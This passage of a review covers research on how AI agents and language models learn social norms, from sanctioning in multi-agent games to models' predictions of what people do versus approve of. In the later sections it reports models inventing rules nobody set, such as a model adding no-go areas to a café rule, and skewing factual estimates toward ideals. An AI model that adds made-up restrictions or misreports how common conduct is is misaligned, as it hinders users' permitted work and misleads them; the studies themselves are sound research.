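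The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a while. When training continued, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers suspect that once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier got no new examples of it and stopped predicting the group's disapproval, so the behaviour came back. Another possibility is that stray zaps taught the classifier to recommend punishing cooperative agents. Freezing the classifier avoids both problems, but it then can't learn about later changes in what the group approves of.

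Oldenburg and Tan's novices had trouble when group members needed different roles. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* extends sanctions to such groups. An evolutionary search found norms that let agents learn a nearly optimal division of work within their lifetimes, so the agents did not have to discover the norms themselves.

### Why a pointless rule can help

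Punishment can also teach agents to avoid a harm that they don't recognise for themselves. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, had groups of eight agents gather berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, its later berries were worth only 1 point. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

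- No rules.
- A taboo on the pink berry. An agent that ate one changed colour in the eyes of the others.
- The same taboo, plus a "silly rule" against eating a harmless berry.

A zap took 35 points from its target. The agent that fired it gained 15 points if the target had broken a taboo and lost 20 if it had not.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because its effects came too long after the meal. They did learn under the taboo, because punishment came sooner. Adding the silly rule further raised the group's total reward in the middle stages of training, even though the group spent effort punishing a harmless act.

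Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. With two taboo berries there were more offenders to catch, so the agents became good at punishing sooner. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the rule, but an agent has to learn to comply with each rule separately, and it learns faster when punishment is quick and reliable. The researchers also tested each agent in a room containing only a single berry or a single offender. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to zap the offender and more likely to avoid the pink berry.

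The environment marked offenders, so the agents could punish them without first working out which acts were taboo. It also rewarded the agents for punishing, which can backfire among people. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, dictators were less cooperative when the person who could punish them was paid for doing so. The effect disappeared when the dictators knew that the punisher could act only against those who had kept all the money. A penalty is also weaker evidence of a norm when the punisher profits from it, because they might have imposed it even without a norm.

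### Are norms made of sanctions?

Vinitsky's agents only predict what the group will punish, without any concept of what anyone *ought* to do. On one view, that is enough for a norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, call behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. It must also apply among strangers in a large group, not just within a family.

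Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval, and they argue that much of its influence is on third parties. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears it, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. Leibo and colleagues expect newcomers to pick up a group's norms by observing such sanctions.

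The poisonous-berry study treats a norm as a scheme that sorts conduct into approved and taboo, and that enforcement keeps in place. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and a co-author of the study, gives a related view in *Community Perspective*, an interview for the research initiative AI2050. She describes human values as an equilibrium that a group reaches rather than a fixed truth that developers can build into a machine. Bus passengers, for example, track the equilibrium by noticing how others react to bad language, or to people who won't give up a seat to someone who is pregnant.

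Her fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya suggests that some punishments carry more authority than others. Turkana elders settle disputes at meetings, where they might order a man who stole a goat to pay three. Respondents said they would feel less obliged to help enforce such a decision if the elders had broken their rules by not announcing the meeting in every village.

Bicchieri's definition makes sanctions optional, so the traveller who tips at a diner she will never visit again is still following a norm. The red-light experiments support this definition, since people disapproved of jumping the light and mostly waited even though nobody punished them for jumping it. A defender of the sanction view could reply that people had learned the rule on real roads, where the police punish drivers for breaking it.

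A definition of norms that doesn't require sanctions needs another way to exclude mere copying. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* asks whether conformity learned from others is enough for a norm, and gives the example of female fruit flies that copy one another's choice of mates until a local tradition forms. Bicchieri's definition can exclude the flies because they presumably have no beliefs about what other flies expect of them.

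The sanction view has a practical advantage for building a norm learner, because a machine can record sanctions but not beliefs. It also gives a sensible answer about the village where everyone enforces a rule that hardly anyone likes. It works less well for a norm that nobody breaks, because there are no sanctions to observe. Its defenders can say that the norm consists of how people *would* respond to a violation, but an observer would have to infer that, just as she would have to infer people's beliefs.

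### When a rebuke misleads

At the bus stop, one person in ten pushes on and about a third of those who do draw a rebuke, so an observer sees a rebuke for roughly every 33 people. If only one person in a thousand pushed on, she would have to watch more than 3,000 people to see one. Until she saw a rebuke, she couldn't tell whether the others would be outraged by a violation or wouldn't care.

People also react badly to things that no norm forbids. According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, much enforcement may happen simply because people like what is familiar, feel uneasy when something unexpected happens, and are less friendly to whoever caused it. If so, a man in an unusual hat may get hostile looks in a town with no norm about hats. A learner that took those looks as disapproval would again confuse what is uncommon with what is forbidden.

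Even a sincere rebuke shows only one person's reaction, and the wine-tasting experiments found that people may privately doubt a rule yet criticise others for breaking it. Such a rebuke is poor evidence of the critic's personal normative belief. But it can be good evidence of a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, since it gives everyone who hears it a reason to expect disapproval.

The wording of disapproval can help show whether it appeals to a norm. "I do not like your behavior" expresses a personal reaction, while "Your behavior is inappropriate" appeals to a standard that others are supposed to share. Explaining the standard may also make punishment more effective. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and a combination of the two in a game where players contribute to a common fund, and found that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a message about the norm.

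### Judging facts and judging violations

Developers rarely train AI systems on rebukes observed in public. They usually pay people to label examples, and the labels depend on the question asked, even when two questions seem equivalent. For example, a company that wants a system to enforce a dress code forbidding short skirts could ask people whether each skirt is short, or whether each outfit breaks the code.

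Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people's factual labels can differ from their judgments about whether a rule was broken. The researchers wrote four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts, and 20 people judged each item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a person reported any of the three features. In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then gave their reasons.

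People found fewer violations when they judged the violation directly. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. In close cases, participants seem to have leaned towards finding no violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that a mistaken verdict might harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. The difference remained when people in another factual condition were told what the judgements were about, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office, so missing context doesn't seem to explain it.

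The models differed in the same direction as the labels they were trained on. Those trained on factual labels predicted people's verdicts less accurately and were more likely to flag violations where people saw none. Using factual labels reduced accuracy as much as removing 50 to 95 per cent of the training data. For forum comments, replacing a smaller model trained on factual labels with a larger one improved accuracy by about 2 per cent, while switching the smaller model to normative labels improved it by about 5.5 per cent. A company could therefore build a system that identifies every fact as its labellers would, and still punish people they would have let off.

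### What to ask the raters

Neither question in that study was about other people. Raters who answered "Is this dog large?" gave a factual belief about one dog, not an empirical expectation about which dogs people keep. When they answered "Does this dog break the rule?", they gave their own verdict under a rule that someone else had supplied. Training from human feedback usually has the same limitation, because a rater who picks the better of two answers gives her own verdict or applies the developer's instructions, rather than saying what she thinks others would approve of.

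With enough raters from the right community, a developer can combine their verdicts to learn what people there really think. This is valuable, but it can give a false picture of what they expect of one another. A model trained only on the private opinions of the married men in Riyadh would learn that most of them supported women working outside the home, but not that most underestimated how many other men did too. It might therefore overestimate how many would sign their wives up for the job-matching app.

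A developer who wants each kind of belief has to ask for it separately. At the bus stop, the questions might be:

| Belief | Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical expectation | "Out of 100 people at this stop, how many let others off first?" | Count the people who do |
| Personal normative belief | "Do you think people should let others off first?" | Let people answer anonymously |
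| Normative expectation | "Out of 100 people at this stop, how many think one should let others off first?" | Compare it with the group's own anonymous answers |
| Expected sanction | "If someone pushed on, how likely is it that anyone would object?" | Record what happens when someone does |

A developer can pay raters for accuracy on every question except the one about their own opinion. Krupka and Weber's method pays raters for matching one another. It costs less because it needs only one round of questions, but it wouldn't have revealed the misunderstanding in Riyadh. The questions also have to name the right group. For the new mother in Sierra Leone, that group is her mother-in-law and the older women, not "most people".

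Hadfield suggests that an AI system that is unsure about an action could ask what a group would think of it, or assemble "a little jury". If the jurors give only their own verdicts, the system learns what they approve of but not what they believe their neighbours would say, so it has to ask about that too.

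## Do language models keep what people do apart from what people approve of?

A developer could put the same questions to a language model instead of to raters. But the model's answers would come largely from text, and text rarely separates what people do from what they approve of. "We don't talk with our mouths full" looks like a report of what a family does, but a parent who says it to a child is stating a rule. "Everyone fiddles their expenses" could be a report, a complaint or an excuse. A model can learn to predict the next word of such sentences without learning which ones describe behavior and which ones judge it.

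People also write more about the unusual than the ordinary. Suppose one clerk in 100 takes bribes, and writers cover one in ten of the clerks who do but only one in 10,000 of those who don't. Corrupt clerks would then outnumber honest ones in print by about ten to one. A reader who counted cases would wrongly conclude that most clerks take bribes, but could still tell correctly from the tone of the articles that people condemn bribery. Text also contains surveys and statistics that could correct the count, so we have to test models to find out what they have learned.

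A test could measure what a model knows about how people behave, what they personally judge to be right or wrong, or what their normative expectations are. Some tests instead ask for the model's own judgment or choice, which may not show what it can predict about people.

### Three questions about a whistleblower

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) put three questions about the same crimes to six models. Each prompt described someone witnessing an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crimes had four levels of severity. The frauds, for example, ranged from padding a travel claim by 20 dollars to padding a department's budget by 20,000. The model had to answer yes or no to one of the questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it in that situation?" Variations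 in wording brought the total to 1,296 prompts, 432 for each question. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B.

The models nearly always said that reporting was right. Across the 16 combinations of severity and closeness, the median share of answers in favour of reporting was above 90 per cent for every model. When asked whether people report such crimes, the models said yes around half the time on average, and less often the closer the culprit was to the witness. When asked what they would do themselves, they chose reporting more than 90 per cent of the time on average. In a case where the witness's best friend had broken into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting him was right because friendship shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but that loyalty would stop people from reporting him.

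These models therefore gave different answers about conduct and approval when asked about each separately. The question about what people do tests knowledge of conduct, although "people" doesn't specify a community. The question about what is right asks for the model's own verdict, though the study uses it to measure what society approves of. None of the three questions tests knowledge of normative expectations. A woman who sees her brother commit a fraud may think she ought to report him and believe her whole family would condemn her for it, but no question asked about the second belief.

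It is also unclear how accurate the predictions of conduct were. They correlated closely with the judgements of four annotators on 80 cases. But according to the study's description, the annotators, who were members of the research team, judged whether each case *should* be reported, not whether people would report it. The study acknowledges that it cannot show how well the predictions match real behaviour. The direction of the predictions is plausible, since earlier research found that human witnesses are more likely to report serious crimes and less likely to report people close to them.

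The study suggests that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, may link the model's choices to its judgements of what is right. It compared four versions of OLMo, an open model. Two of them predicted that people would report only 11 and 13 per cent of the crimes. The same two answered that they would report 53 and 61 per cent themselves, closer to the 84 and 77 per cent they judged it right to report. Another version predicted that people would report more often than it judged right. All four versions had already been through post-training, so the comparison can't show what a model would have chosen without it.

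### Answers that drift towards the ideal

Conduct and approval can also mix when the question is purely about conduct. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, asked GPT-4 about 500 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. For each one they asked for the average, for the ideal, and simply for "the number". If *A* is the average the model reports, *I* the ideal and *S* its answer to the plain question, the drift is

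α = (*A* − *S*) × sign(*A* − *I*)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the plain answer falls on the ideal side of the average. Suppose a model's answers are four hours for the average amount people watch, two for the ideal amount, and three for the plain question. Then α is 1. Dividing α by the two-hour distance between the average and the ideal gives one half, so the plain answer is halfway from the average to the ideal.

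Excluding the questions that failed and those where the average and the ideal were equal left 444 quantities. The plain answer was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of them, or 68 per cent, compared with about half expected by chance.

Skewed data could explain some of this. A few people watch television all day, which pulls the average above what a typical person watches. A model that described a typical person would then give a number below the average, which is also the direction of the ideal. But skew can't explain the results of a second experiment, about an invented hobby called "glubbing". The researchers gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a symmetrical bell curve with an average of 45, along with a grade from A+ to D− for each number. The model then either reported the average or picked a sample number, and the researchers repeated this 100 times for each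 way of grading.

| Which hours earned the best grades | Average the model reported | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Close to 45 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could state the average correctly, but the numbers it picked still shifted towards those with better grades. The shift was much larger when the low numbers had the better grades.

Post-training seems to strengthen the drift, but learning to predict text was enough to produce a good part of it. In the smaller of two Llama 3 models, the plain answer was on the ideal side for 61 per cent of quantities before post-training and 72 per cent after it. In the larger model, the share rose from 73 to 78 per cent.

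People drift towards the ideal too, and Sivaprasad and colleagues modelled their experiments on earlier studies of people. However, how far GPT-4 drifted on a given quantity was unrelated to how far people did, with a correlation of −0.02. The researchers conclude that the model's ideals may not match ours. They also asked GPT-4 to play a doctor and estimate recovery times for 35 sets of symptoms. For 26 of them, its estimate was on the ideal side of its own average, and the ideal was usually the shorter time. A hospital that used these estimates to plan its capacity might have too few beds.

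The experiment with the 500 quantities tests whether a model's statements about conduct are consistent with each other. It doesn't test whether they are true, because the researchers compared the plain answers with the model's own averages rather than with real statistics. The ideal is also the model's own judgment, and the experiment doesn't measure normative expectations.

There seems to be no published test of this measure on the models of 2026. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied a related problem, mainly using GPT-4o, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When they told the model to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, it answered A in all 200 attempts. It gave the right percentages when they asked it to describe the same distribution.

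The same thing happened with 100 questions from American opinion surveys. One method had the model answer each question as 100 different respondents and added up the results. The other asked it once how the public's answers were distributed. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the real survey) to 1 (no overlap), role-playing had an error of 0.46 and the single question an error of 0.22. Jang and colleagues did not test whether the repeated answer tends to be the approved one, but their result and the glubbing experiment both suggest that someone who wants to know what people do should ask a model for a rate or an average rather than an example.

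### How well do models predict people's verdicts?

Language models are very good at predicting what Americans find appropriate. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating. Its estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any single participant's ratings. In a follow-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7 per cent of the participants, GPT-5 closer than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96 per cent.

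The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because the models guessed the average rating while the participants gave their own. A man who sees nothing wrong with swearing on a bus might give it an 8 while knowing that most people would give it a 2, and the study would count him as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard rather than their own taste. That may be largely true, but a fairer comparison would have paid participants to guess the average too.

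Some of GPT-4.5's errors were large. It predicted a rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but people rated it 6.4, perhaps because they pictured a prayer book while the model's estimate reflected novels. It also badly underestimated how acceptable people find waving to a friend in one's own room.

This is mainly a test of knowledge of personal verdicts, since nobody asked the participants what they thought other people would say.

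The models are much worse at estimating how norms differ between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society. On average, the models' estimates differed between societies by 43 to 49 per cent as much as the measured ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33.

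These results are compatible with the success in the United States, because much of the variation within a single country is between scenarios that most people anywhere would rank the same way, such as fighting in church and drinking water in a park. A model can get that ranking right while capturing little of what distinguishes Algeria from Saudi Arabia. People in those two countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models recovered the difference between their answers, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Across 16 societies, prompting in the local language helped only modestly.

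The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour they consider vulgar. If so, this is another case where text contains little about ordinary behaviour, but the study covered only 15 behaviours. When the prompt didn't name a society, three of the four models gave estimates closer to their estimates for the United States than to those for any other country. A developer who asks what is appropriate without naming a society may therefore get an answer that fits the United States better than other countries.

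Again, the benchmark consists of personal verdicts. The people who gave them were not representative of their countries, and about 70 per cent were students. The unrepresentative sample probably doesn't explain the poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its accuracy.

### Who would object, and who should?

A model might know that people disapprove of something and still misjudge what they would do about it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri, tested this in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) with 450 short stories about everyday violations, drawn mostly from situations described on Reddit. They asked 871 people, recruited online for a study of American norms, what observers would and should do about each violation. The observers were close friends and family, acquaintances and coworkers, or strangers. The options included doing nothing,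 gossiping, confronting the violator, informing an authority and staying away.

People expected more restraint from more distant observers. "Do nothing" made up 22 per cent of responses for friends and family, 38 per cent for acquaintances and 60 per cent for strangers. Direct confrontation fell from 35 per cent for friends and family to 8 per cent for strangers.

The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted punishment in many cases where people expected none. The smaller open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by as much as 66 percentage points. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models switched from gossip towards confrontation, while people still favoured restraint.

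The models' predictions were also less accurate for "should" than for "would". Rai and colleagues scored how well each model distinguished violations that draw a sanction from those that don't, with 1 as a perfect score. For friends and family, the average score was 0.69 for "would" and 0.62 for "should". For acquaintances, it was 0.56 and 0.46. Rai and colleagues also report higher averages for "would", about 0.8 and 0.7, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

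Rai and colleagues conclude that models learn regularities in behaviour more easily than the normative expectations behind them. The data don't quite establish this. The wording suggests that participants gave their own opinion of what observers should do. If so, the "should" question measured personal opinions about punishment, not normative expectations. The "would" answers are empirical expectations, not records of behaviour, and Rai and colleagues note that people may overestimate how often others punish. The models could therefore be even further from real behaviour than the comparison suggests.

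One likely cause is that people write about violations that made them angry but seldom about ones they ignored. Rai and colleagues also suspect that post-training rewards firm condemnation, but they didn't test any models without it. They worry that people who ask a chatbot how others will react could start to believe that their community is more punitive than it is. This would be pluralistic ignorance caused by a chatbot, but it remains a conjecture because the study didn't measure any effect on users.

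### Can models recognise a false consensus?

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) offers some evidence on whether models can predict pluralistic ignorance. It uses a survey that asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. On average across countries, people underestimated others' willingness to give by 28.7 percentage points. Four models estimated what people in each country *believed* about others.

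| | Average underestimate it predicted, with all the data | Error when told only the country | Error when also told how many were really willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3 points | 7.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.0 points | 8.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4 points | 9.0 points | 13.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2 points | 13.0 points | 14.9 points |

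The true figure for people's willingness helped Claude and Llama but misled GPT-4o mini and Gemini. Those two kept their estimates too close to it, as if people's beliefs about others matched what others really wanted, even though the prompt with all the data explicitly asked for beliefs and not actual willingness. Claude and Llama allowed more realistically for people's misperception of others.

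A simple statistical formula fitted to the survey data did about as well as Claude, so good predictions don't require a detailed understanding of why people misjudge each other. The survey's results may also have been in the models' training data. Powdthavee and Geiger think this is unlikely to explain the models' accuracy, because giving them one country's data under another country's name barely changed the errors.

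Willingness to pay is closer to conduct than to approval, so this mostly tests whether models know people's empirical expectations. The researchers also asked the models 24 questions about how far Americans misjudge public support for climate policies. The average error was 3.7 points for Llama, 8.3 for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o mini, while Gemini gave no predictions. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to measuring what a model knows about people's normative expectations, although someone can support a carbon tax without thinking her neighbours ought to act differently.

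YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, tried to produce pluralistic ignorance among models. In each discussion, the same model played 20 simulated people. The prompts gave 16 of them reasons to oppose a policy, told them that others seemed to support it, and asked them to share their thoughts while fitting in. The other four were told to support it openly. Across 100 scenarios and eight models, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents' public statements did not express opposition.

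After the discussion, YS asked the opponents simulated by three of the models what percentage of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80 per cent, but the average estimate was 66 per cent with GPT-4o mini, 49 per cent with GPT-4o and 42 per cent with Kimi-K2.7. Like the students who watched each other drink, these opponents underestimated private dissent after seeing little dissent in public.

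Much of this conformity came from the design. When YS removed both the claim that others were supportive and the instruction to fit in, conformity fell from 92 to 52 per cent for Llama 3.3 but hardly changed for Kimi. The keyword-based scoring agreed with human judges in 82 per cent of cases and counted neutral statements as conforming. The study had no matching human group, so the results can't show whether the models conform more than people do.

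The simulated groups also responded oddly when told the truth about what members privately thought. In one version, a participant announced that an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent of the group opposed. With GPT-4o, this led to a large rise in open opposition in 25 per cent of scenarios, while a vaguer remark that several people privately shared the speaker's concerns led to one in 64 per cent. With Kimi, neither statement ever did. A planner who relied on such a simulation might conclude that publishing a poll is useless, but in Riyadh, learning the true number changed what some of the men did.

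None of these studies tests whether a chatbot corrects pluralistic ignorance in its users or passes it on. A researcher could test this on an issue where surveys have measured both people's private opinions and what they think others' opinions are. She would ask people what they think their neighbours believe, let them discuss the issue with a chatbot, and ask them again.

### Is it a fault to choose what is approved?

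In the whistleblower study, the models predicted that people would often stay silent but said they would speak up themselves. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* treats this mainly as a shortcoming. It argues that advice from such a model may seem detached from how people live, and that the models give too little weight to loyalty. In some cultures, including parts of East and South Asia, loyalty to relatives is a moral duty and not just a temptation to stay silent.

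The opposite reading is that the training worked. In training from human feedback, raters will usually prefer an answer that reports a violent assault to one that covers it up. Few people would want an office assistant that predicted its colleagues would take bribes and then took them too. A language model also has no brother or best friend to protect, so its answer to "Do you report it?" is at most a statement about a hypothetical choice. The study didn't observe what any model did when it had a crime to report.

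The second reading explains the choice itself more convincingly. A model can predict one thing and choose another without being defective, because prediction and choice answer different questions. We would not call a person inconsistent if she expected other drivers to speed but drove slowly herself. These experiments don't settle how an AI *should* choose when what people do differs from what they approve of.

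The objection about loyalty is stronger because it concerns whose approval the model follows. The study compared the models' choices with their own verdicts, not with those of any particular community. Models are poor at telling one society's norms from another's, so a model that does what it judges right may be following a roughly American standard in a place that doesn't share it.

Developers may have wanted models to prefer conduct that people approve of, but they had no reason to want models to misreport how common that conduct is. A doctor who wants to know how long patients take to recover is not helped by an answer skewed towards how long they ought to take. Someone deciding whether to report a relative is likewise not helped by an exaggerated forecast of who will condemn her.

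## Can AI agents learn an unfamiliar community's norms by taking part?

Li and colleagues use the example of a robot starting work in a care home to explain why knowing everyday norms isn't enough. The robot may already know from its training text that people should queue and shouldn't shout, but it won't know how these residents line up for snacks or when someone may change the television channel. A newcomer has to work out these rules from how the group's members behave and what they object to.

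One study tested AI models in simulated cafés and shops with hidden rules. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, reached 96 per cent of its goals, but it completed its task without breaking the hidden rule in only 55 per cent of episodes. The best human results for each rule averaged 88 per cent. A red mark showed at once who had broken the rule, which is clearer feedback than people usually get, because groups often respond to a breach with silence or exclusion and don't explain why.

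### A debate with a hidden rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn from that kind of response. A newcomer debated two members of an established group, all three of them language models. They discussed each of 50 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, reading one another's reasoning and revising their answers. The members followed a hidden rule in every message, such as including a lightning bolt. They shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message had also followed the rule. Otherwise, they replied "No response."

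The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, answered more questions correctly when it could read the members' reasoning. Early on, it mostly watched the members talk to each other, but it took part more often as the debates went on.

The 48 rules were all arbitrary. Some required a symbol, a phrase or a certain length, such as fewer than 30 words. Others required invented words, such as "drendal" in place of "and". The rules were meant to be ones a newcomer could learn only from the debate, not from its training text. This is more true of "drendal" than of some others. Chatbots often write at least three paragraphs anyway, so a newcomer could follow the rule requiring that without having learned it.

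In the simplest version, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates. It rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model, and it answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly. But its instructions never mentioned a rule. They only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others wouldn't engage. A fairer test of memory would have included a sentence saying the group had a hidden rule.

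### Four ways to help the newcomer

Wynn and colleagues then added a component that rewrote the newcomer's draft before the members saw it. The component could run on a more capable model than the newcomer. They tried four designs, and the percentages below are the share of rounds in which the newcomer's message followed the rule.

| Component | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | Reads past conversations and edits the draft to match how the members write | 61% on average, the best of the four |
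| Inferring, then editing | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to fit the description | 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano, 6% with Qwen3 8B |
| Modelling others' beliefs | Estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly each one enforces it, then edits | Did well on rules about symbols |
| Contrasting | Compares the members' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer, then edits | Learned some rules very well and never followed many others |

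A component that edits messages directly has an advantage because it doesn't need to identify the rule. If every message it reads contains a lightning bolt, it can add one to match their style. A component that first describes the rule will repeat any mistake in that description each time it edits.

In a separate test of six rules, modelling beliefs raised the compliance of the weakest model, Qwen3 8B, to 20 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for inferring and editing. The researchers also tried a version that estimated what the members thought of the newcomer, such as whether they saw it as complying. That estimate is closer to a normative expectation, but this version raised compliance by only about one percentage point, far too little to be meaningful with six rules.

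The choice of model mattered about as much as the design. Across the components, compliance averaged 69 per cent with Gemma 4 31B, 36 per cent with Qwen3 8B and 35 per cent with GPT-5 Nano.

Some failures had little to do with learning. Newcomers followed rules that required a small insertion 61 per cent of the time, but rules that required an exact count only 17 per cent of the time. A model can learn that it must use the word "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Nearly identical rules also produced very different results. With direct editing, Qwen3 8B opened its messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when a rule required that word, but with "zorbax" only 2 per cent of the time when a rule required that one. The averages therefore depend on which rules the researchers chose.

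### Copying habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer can comply with a group's rules just by copying whatever the members do, so high compliance doesn't show that it has learned what the group insists on. To distinguish copying from learning the rules, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, the rule might be to include a lightning bolt in each message, while one member also adds a star and another uses the word "velmish". The members still answer a message that has a bolt but no star. A newcomer that had learned the rule would use the bolt and could leave out the star and "velmish".

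The newcomers copied the habits along with the rule. Models that followed the rule better also copied the habits more often, and many models copied habits more often than they followed the rule. That last comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers counted a message as copying habits if it copied any one of them. A newcomer that independently copied each of three habits 40 per cent of the time would copy at least one in 78 per cent of its messages.

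The components' written descriptions of the rule are more informative. In one debate, the rule required only a lightning bolt, but the belief-modelling component wrote that every response must include the bolt, a star, and the words "side" and "velmish". It also invented purposes for the symbols, saying that bolts marked paragraphs and stars marked secondary points. In another debate, the rule required a star, but the contrasting component described only "velmish".

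Attending to refusals helped a little. The contrasting and belief-modelling components, which were designed to use refusals, copied somewhat fewer habits than the component that inferred a rule from the members' messages alone. But they too tended to copy more as their descriptions of the rule became more accurate. Part of this improvement may also have come from the contrasting component's editing instructions, which banned special characters although a third of the rules required one. The ban could have stopped the component from copying stars, and it may also explain some of the rules it never followed.

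### Why copying everything hides the rule

A newcomer that copies everything will get answers, but it won't find out which part of its message mattered. The answers tell it no more than the sight of people waiting told the observer at the bus stop. To learn more, the newcomer has to leave something out:

| The newcomer's message includes | The members | What the newcomer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt, star and "velmish" | Answer | Nothing about which one matters |
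| Bolt and star | Answer | "Velmish" isn't required |
| Bolt | Answer | The star isn't required either |
| Star | Refuse | The bolt is required |

In this invented example, the newcomer has to be refused once to learn the rule. The real debates ran for up to 150 rounds, which left time for such tests, but none of the components included an instruction to try them. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should check whether the members would still have refused a message without a particular feature.

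The members' conduct also helped distinguish the rule from habits, because each habit belonged to an individual member and only the rule appeared in everyone's messages. However, the belief-modelling component received the messages without author labels, which made this clue harder to use.

The members never broke the rule, which made their conduct unusually reliable evidence, since a real group may often ignore rules it cares about and share habits that don't matter to it. But because no member broke it, the newcomer never saw anyone else being refused and could learn from refusals only by making its own mistakes. The refusals also came without a reason, whereas the woman in the ice-cream queue told the man what he had done wrong.

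### Making copying expensive

A cautious newcomer might copy an extra star even if it doubted that anyone cared, because copying it takes almost no effort and leaving out a symbol that turns out to matter wastes a round of discussion. Wynn and colleagues tried to remove this reason for copying by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or working through at least twelve numbered steps. They told the newcomer and its component about the limit. A newcomer that copied the sonnet might have no room left for its answer or for the rule.

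Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply with nearly every combination of model and component, and each fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. The drops were especially large for the combinations that had copied the most in the first test, and the researchers conclude that the newcomers had kept copying. That is plausible, but long habits, such as fourteen lines of verse, could also make the rule harder to notice, because a single lightning bolt is easy to miss after them. Repeating the test with the same habits and no word limit would help separate these explanations.

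The researchers also conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem. The debate results are weak evidence for this, because the strongest model whose average they report inside the components was Gemma 4 31B, which is much less capable than the leading models. Li and colleagues tested stronger models, with mixed results. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an added habit for the rule. But when Li and colleagues split each model's final beliefs into separate rules, 43 per cent of those stated by Claude Opus 5 had no basis in the real rule. In one case it correctly learned how a queue should bend, but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. Such additions may do little harm in a simulated café, but a care robot that invented no-go areas could be much less useful.

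Training helped only slightly. Li and colleagues trained a small model on some rules and tested it on others of the same kind. The most successful version was trained both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents had broken a rule. Its success rate rose from 0 to 14 per cent, but it learned almost nothing from watching others.

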